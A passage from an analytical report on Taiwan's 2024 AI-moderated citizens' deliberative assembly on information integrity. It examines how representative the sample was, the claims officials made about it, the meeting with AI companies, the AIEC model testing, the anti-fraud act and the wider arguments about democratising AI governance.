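The one figure that stands out could also be a misprint, since the report contains several other mistakes, though none affects the main results. It lists 233 men and 213 women, which adds up to 446 people, not 436 (223 men would fit the total). It describes five groups of practitioners in one place and 12 in another. It gives participants' average rating of how well they now understood the challenges facing AI as 9.52 out of 10, although their other ratings for understanding were about 7.6. It also gives the number of experts on the panel as eight, while Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly for utilizing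 AI to promote information integrity* gives it as ten.

If the figure is right, it is the best evidence from this event that Deliberative Polling was worth doing. An ordinary poll would have shown MODA that five in six people wanted compulsory disclosure, but not that a third of that support could disappear in an afternoon. In April, Tang put three points of consensus to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI: labels and sources for AI-generated material, temporary suspension of users who persistently post deceptive content, and watermarks or similar marks of origin. Compulsory disclosure was not among them.

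### How closely the participants resembled Taiwan

Tang told the British visitors that the participants were "statistically representative", and that this gave legislators and other ministers confidence that the results reflected the whole population. Tang later said that the 447 participants matched the population in gender, education, place of residence and occupation.

MODA's figures don't support the claims about education and occupation. Of the 436 people who completed both surveys, 53.6% had a college degree and another 34.7% had a graduate degree, leaving fewer than 12% with less education. The share who needed a computer or the internet at work was 92.7%, compared with the target of 53.6%. This gap is even stranger because the target figure was for employees, while 29.4% of the participants were 60 or older and many of them had presumably retired.

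The organisers weighted the answers only by gender, age and region, counting people from under-represented groups more heavily. This cannot correct for education. Suppose 90% of people with degrees and 60% of people without them support a proposal. A sample in which 88% have degrees would show 86% support, but if only half the population had degrees, the true figure would be 75%. MODA did not publish the results by education, so nobody knows whether opinions on these proposals differed this much.

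The ministry's news release called the participants "everyday citizens", but 104 of the 436 (23.8%) worked in digital jobs. Some of these had come through the separate recruitment drive, and the published percentages do not distinguish their answers from everyone else's. A later ministry release, *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Is Committed to Promoting Trustworthy AI*, more accurately describes the event as a mixture of experts, scholars, citizens, communities and digital professionals.

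MODA texted randomly chosen phone numbers, but only about one recipient in a hundred gave a valid reply. People who answer a government text about AI and then give up a Saturday afternoon are probably more interested in the subject than most, and may trust the government more. Matching them to the population by age and gender does not remove this difference. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, warn that using AI to run discussions carries a penalty and could create a new divide in public deliberation. Taiwan's invitation named AI as the topic, so it could have put off people who dislike the technology even before they learned that software would moderate the discussion.

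MODA mentions no control group for the survey. The organisers could have given the same two surveys to similar people who did not attend. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of a change came from the discussion, from the news, or from answering the same questions twice. This matters little for the levels of support, but much more for the claims about trust and learning. A fall of 27.5 points is probably too large to be explained by the news or the repeated questions, unless there was a major news story about algorithms in those weeks.

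Even with these faults, the 2024 sample was considerably better than the 2023 one. People with no connection to MODA could receive an invitation, and the organisers matched those they selected to the population on three characteristics. The results are reasonable evidence of what educated, digitally active people in Taiwan thought after a few hours of discussion, but weaker evidence about people with less schooling, who may differ in how they use platforms and recognise scams.

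### The organisers' defence of the method

Tang argued for the format mainly on speed and cost. Tang said the ministry's digital industries office could run the online event for "a couple thousand US dollars" and did not have to find a venue or reimburse rail tickets. When one of the visitors asked whether faster deliberation meant lower quality, Tang partly agreed, saying that face-to-face meetings like those of 2023 give more nuance and suit the stage when nobody yet knows what the problems are. Tang thought the problem was clear by 2024, because legislators had seen scammers impersonate them and the public already felt the harm, so more nuance would have added little legitimacy.

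This argument is fair for a narrow question about fraudulent advertisements, but less convincing for the participants' full agenda, which included who should supervise platforms and what platforms should disclose. A few hours of discussion changed a great many answers on disclosure, so it is hard to be confident that opinion had settled by the end of the afternoon.

Tang responded to concerns about people without internet access by arguing that the relevant public for a question about online information is people who are online, and that this is nearly everyone in Taiwan except perhaps the very old. Some older participants were glad not to have to travel. These points address the concern about access quite well, but they do not explain why so few people without a degree took part.

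Participants rated the platform 8.47 out of 10 for giving everyone an opportunity to take part and 8.12 for relatively equal participation. They rated the group discussions lower, at 7.04, for covering the important aspects of the topics. These ratings come from people who chose to attend and stayed to the end, and no group had a human moderator for comparison.

Stanford's researchers have studied that comparison elsewhere. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) investigates whether an AI-assisted moderator can produce some of the effects of face-to-face Deliberative Polls. *Good deliberation regardless of mode*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, compares automated moderation with human moderators both online and in person. In October 2024, Fan and Siu presented a paper on whether AI tools make deliberation fairer, using an online citizens' assembly as the case. This is serious work, although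 much of it comes from people who built the platform or ran events on it.

MODA's published survey report does not include the final vote that Tang later described, in which more than 85% of the participants were happy with a "bundle" of policies and the other 15% said they could live with it. The report has 17 separate ratings, none with an option for people who could live with a policy they did not favour. On most of them, between 10% and 25% of participants were neutral or opposed.

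## What changed in Taiwan, and the dispute over public input (April 2024 to 2026)

On 17 April 2024, less than four weeks after the assembly, Tang met representatives of Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tang wanted them to respond to the assembly's demands on labels, deceptive accounts and watermarks, and to let the government's evaluation centre, the AIEC, test their language models. According to the transcript that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published, Tang told them, "I'm not speaking as a regulator here."

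The four companies mostly replied by describing what they already did, and none announced a new measure in response to the assembly. Google had recently begun requiring YouTube creators to disclose realistic AI-made content, and it put an invisible watermark in the images its models generated. Meta's Max Chen said the company reduced the reach of people who repeatedly posted misinformation and could eventually remove them, but added that AI-made content is not necessarily harmful. OpenAI's Teddy Lee said it attached a record of origin to its AI-generated images, but that anyone could remove the record by taking a screenshot. Microsoft sent written comments afterwards that largely restated its existing principles and its commitments to the White House.

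They differed more over testing. Tang wanted the AIEC to have access to new versions of models shortly before release, so that it could warn a company if one had got worse at something people in Taiwan cared about. One sample test checked whether a model, when asked for potatoes in Taiwanese Mandarin, used the local word rather than the mainland Chinese one, which means peanuts in Taiwan.

Chen said anyone could download and test Meta's open Llama models, and that he would be interested in the results. Lee said OpenAI already gave outside researchers access and could imagine something similar for the AIEC. Google's Anita Chen objected that submitting models might conflict with privacy, security and trade secrets, and said Google would prefer to supply documentation. When Tang explained that the AIEC only needed to send prompts to a model, she agreed to take the request back to her team. Microsoft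 said it licensed its models from OpenAI and could not comment.

Tang counted "essentially two commitments", from OpenAI and Meta. This was generous, since Lee had offered only to explore the idea and the AIEC could test Llama without anyone's permission. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs went further in its report on the assembly, writing that the companies had "expressed a positive attitude" towards providing models they were developing. That describes OpenAI's answer reasonably well, but not Google's or Microsoft's.

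### Which models the AIEC tested

The AIEC had assessed 163 models by July 2026, according to Taiwan News. That September, the ministry published results for 188 Taiwanese and foreign models. 吳 (2026), in *數發部台灣主權AI評測出爐 本土模型「雅婷智慧」奪第4*, reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the top three places and a Taiwanese model from the company Yating came fourth.

This doesn't show that the American companies submitted anything, because the AIEC could have tested their released models as an ordinary customer. The ministry's press release, reproduced as sponsored content in *讓你的AI懂臺灣！數位發展部公布臺灣主權AI評測結果* (邱, 2026), describes four Taiwanese organisations sharing their experience of submitting models. It names no foreign company that submitted one and doesn't mention early access to an unreleased model, which Tang had asked for.

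The 2026 ranking tests Taiwanese language, society and culture, and values, whereas the assembly's participants wanted tests for information integrity. For language and society, the ministry used questions from the past five years of university entrance exams, and for values it relied on matters about which Taiwanese society has some consensus. An assembly would be an obvious way to identify that consensus, but the ministry did not explain in the release how it had done so.

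### Did the assembly produce the anti-fraud law?

The best-known claim about the assembly is that it led to Taiwan's Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act. "We translated those ideas into law," Tang said in one talk, naming this act and the Digital Signature Act of May 2024. In another, Tang called the legislation "crowdsourced by the people". The main dates are:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Probably early 2024 | MODA tells the legislature it is pursuing compulsory digital signatures for online investment advertisements |
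| 23 March 2024 | The assembly meets |
| 17 April 2024 | Tang tells the companies that a coming anti-fraud act "will incorporate some of these measures" |
| 9 May 2024 | The cabinet approves its anti-fraud bills |
| 12 July 2024 | The legislature passes the act |
| 31 July 2024 | The act takes effect |
| September 2024 | MODA designates four foreign advertising platforms that must comply |

Under the cabinet's package, multinational platforms that sell advertising would have to help identify, report and remove fraudulent content, or risk heavy fines and even suspension of their services, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). The Taipei Times (2024) reported that foreign platforms would also have to register with the government, appoint a legal representative in Taiwan and disclose their advertising clients. Under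 the draft, advertisements would have to disclose any AI-generated or deepfaked image of a person.

The package went well beyond what the assembly had discussed. Chin's *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams* lists longer sentences for fraudsters and greater surveillance powers for the police. Chung's *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading* (2024) reports the act's passage. *Taiwan*, a later briefing for businesses by the law firm Baker McKenzie, notes that the act also imposed duties on banks, telecoms companies, online games and cryptocurrency services.

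In later talks, Tang said that the Ministry of Digital Affairs convened the assembly to respond to the harm caused by scam advertisements, and described its members as people chosen "to steer the advertisement-recommendation system together". But none of the four discussion questions in the ministry's report mentions fraud or advertisements, and neither do the 17 proposals with published results. The report says only that the results "correspond" to a draft that the cabinet had recently proposed. When the ministry announced the results, it gave a meeting about AI evaluation as the next step.

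Other records support part of Tang's account. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students* records that on 27 March, four days after the assembly, Tang told visiting students that participants favoured digital signatures and more oversight of large platforms, specifically where people use advertisements or other payments to gain influence. Tang also brought up scammers in the call with British officials that spring, so Tang made the connection with fraud at the time, not years later. Participants had also asked how Taiwan could enforce penalties against foreign companies, and the law addresses this by requiring those companies to have a legal representative in Taiwan.

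But several of the ideas were older than the assembly. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *第11屆第1會期業務報告*, a report to the legislature, lists digital signatures for online investment advertisements as a policy. Its figures stop at the end of January 2024, so the ministry probably wrote it before the assembly. In an undated talk that also seems to predate the assembly, Tang said Taiwan had recently amended a law so that a platform that ignored a warning about a scam advertisement would be liable for the victim's losses. Tang probably meant the 2023 amendment to Taiwan's law on investment advice. In another talk, Tang said all three parties in the legislature were willing to pass amendments of this kind.

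The ministry had other reasons to act. On 15 April, the Taipei Times (2024) complained in an editorial that Facebook users could easily come across a fake cosmetic surgeon selling weight-loss pills or a fake media executive offering stock tips. In its fraud report for the first quarter of 2024, the Ministry of Digital Affairs reproduced a complaint that it was practically invisible in the fight against fraud and that an online poll had found 81% of the public dissatisfied with it.

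It seems most likely that the assembly gave Tang evidence of public support for a law the government was going to propose anyway. It may also have influenced details, such as the rule on labelling AI-generated images of people. A draft from before 23 March would help show what changed, as would a legislator who cited the assembly when voting for the bill. Without such evidence, saying the public "crowdsourced" the law goes too far.

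Tang has also understated how long the law took, saying that it regulated the advertisements "only two months after" the assembly. The cabinet approved the bill 47 days after the assembly, and the legislature passed it on day 111. That is still quick for legislation, partly because work was already under way.

### Scam advertisements since the law

MODA issued its first fine under the act in May 2025. According to Focus Taiwan's *MODA fines Meta NT$1 million for ad disclosure violation under anti-fraud act* (2025), Meta had to pay NT$1 million (about US$33,000) for failing to disclose who had commissioned and funded two Facebook advertisements. That month, Taipei's city government began sending Meta removal notices every day or two. In June and July, the city reported to MODA that Meta had failed to remove some fraudulent advertisements within 24 hours, and asked for fines. Tang later said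 that Facebook changed its behaviour after fines of almost NT$20 million (roughly US$670,000 at the same exchange rate).

Tang has described the law's effect in two ways. In one account, deepfake investment scams were down by more than 94% throughout 2025, "according to official sources", and the problem was "all but solved". In the other, advertisements impersonating people fell by more than 94% within 12 months of the law taking effect. These are different measurements. Advertisements could nearly disappear while many people still lost money, because fraudsters may contact victims through private messages instead.

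The figures that the Ministry of Digital Affairs published in September 2026 don't settle the matter, because removals can rise either when there are more scams or when platforms get better at catching them. Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, and TikTok removed 45,063 over two quarters, from late 2025 to early 2026, after reports from the authorities. The ministry was still asking platforms to improve their detection and to warn users about suspicious messages and friend requests. Advertisements using celebrities' faces may well have fallen by 94%, but online fraud as a whole was clearly still a problem.

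### After Tang left the ministry

In April 2024, Tang told the companies that the ministry aimed to hold at least two assemblies a year. The ministry also promised similar events in its report. Tang left the following month, and there is little sign that assemblies became routine. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *moda x AI*, a page updated in September 2026, lists six aims for AI policy (safety, data, computing power, skills, public services and international standards) but does not include public deliberation among them. Tang also continued to use the March 2024 assembly as the main example in talks after 2025. The ministry may still have held smaller consultations, but it would presumably have mentioned national assemblies if it had been holding two a year.

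The assemblies have a weaker link to Taiwan's AI Basic Act than to the anti-fraud law. The cabinet was drafting the act when MODA joined the programme in 2023, and the legislature passed it in December 2025. MODA's report on the 2024 assembly offered the results as a reference for authorities writing AI rules, but the only bill it named was the one on fraud. The act's general principles, such as transparency and accountability, resemble what participants wanted, but governments and international bodies had been adopting the same principles for years, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the assemblies influenced the act.

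CIP and Tang have continued the work outside the ministry. CIP now runs Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys about AI. Tang has worked with the Oxford researcher Caroline Green on "Civic AI", an approach based on the ethics of care, in which AI systems are accountable to the communities they serve. Tang has also promoted what Tang calls "reverse alignment", which the introduction to a talk in SayIt's *Platform Originals：對齊的另一面* (2026) describes as redesigning institutions and AI infrastructure so that people can understand, question, change, repair and leave them. This would give people more power than the assemblies did, because they could change or leave a system without waiting for its owner to accept a recommendation.

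### How much power did participants have?

Tang has compared the 2024 participants to jurors because the ministry selected them by lottery. Unlike jurors, though, they could not make a binding decision.

The Democracy Levels framework, which Aviv Ovadya and colleagues first published in 2024, is a useful way to assess this. It grades an organisation by how much of a decision it has handed over to a democratic process. At level 0 the organisation decides alone, and at level 1 it still decides but the process informs its decision. At higher levels the process can bind the organisation and eventually determine which issues are taken up.

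By this standard, both of Taiwan's assemblies seem to belong at level 1. MODA chose the subjects and, in 2024, the organisers wrote the proposals. Officials could then use or ignore the answers, and the university team had warned in 2023 that participants would struggle to follow what officials did with them. The public meeting with the companies added some pressure but did not oblige anyone to act. The anti-fraud act created binding duties, but it gave the ministry the power to enforce them. If the government had promised to answer the most popular proposals point by point, as Tang had advised OpenAI to do, it would still not have transferred power, but people could have seen much more easily when it disagreed and why.

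A low level is not necessarily a failure. A few hundred people who took part for an afternoon had no mandate to write law for 23 million others, which is the job of Taiwan's elected legislature. The criticism is more serious for the AI companies, because the public cannot vote their executives out.

### The case against democratising AI

Some critics doubt that more participation is the right goal. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that many decisions about AI don't need democratic approval to be legitimate, and that where public control is needed, legislatures and regulators already exist to provide it. Participation also takes time and money, and the people with the least of both find it hardest to take part. Those who do take part can overlook moral problems, just as officials can. Himmelreich would prefer to make the agencies that govern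 AI work more democratically.

Taiwan's experience supports some of these objections. The assembly partly duplicated ordinary politics, because the legislature was already under pressure to deal with scam advertisements. The low number of participants without a degree in 2024 also supports the worry about unequal participation. The cost objection is weaker for a short online event, though Tang's low cost estimate almost certainly did not include the university's months of work.

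Himmelreich's alternative is also closer to what Taiwan did than the paper's title suggests. An agency arguably becomes more democratic when it asks a sample of citizens how to regulate platforms and then has to explain its decision to a legislature. Taiwan's ministry asked the citizens but did not give that explanation.

Defenders of assemblies reply that elections are too blunt for questions like these. Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* that elections alone no longer guarantee inclusive, responsive or effective government, and that citizens' deliberation can make AI policy more legitimate. The contributors include Tang and Stanford's Alice Siu, who both worked on such assemblies. The argument is plausible, but legitimacy also depends on non-participants knowing about the process and accepting it, and MODA measured trust only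 among participants.

A better argument is that officials can learn things from assemblies that they would otherwise miss. In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) introduces an interview with Tang by noting that polls give only a broad idea of how the public would judge different proposals. Taiwan's best example is the fall in support for disclosing algorithms, although officials learn little from such a result unless someone finds out why it happened.

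Speed is the other main defence, and Taiwan did get from recruitment to results within a few months. But an assembly may arrive at an answer before anyone has checked whether it would work. Nearly 90% of participants wanted users to label or watermark AI-made content, for instance, but the companies warned in April that such marks are easy to remove and that some developers will never add them. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) suggests separating the tasks within AI governance and asking which suit an assembly. Citizens seem well placed to say whether platforms should have to protect people from deepfakes, but engineers should judge whether a particular watermark would do so.

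Some advocates now want assemblies that neither companies nor governments control. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued for involving randomly chosen citizens in governing AI. At the time, the political scientist Hélène Landemore was advising OpenAI's grant programme and Tang was a minister. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments. This independence would prevent a company or ministry from choosing the questions to suit itself, but it would also make the assembly's decisions harder to get adopted, because a government or company would still have to carry them out.
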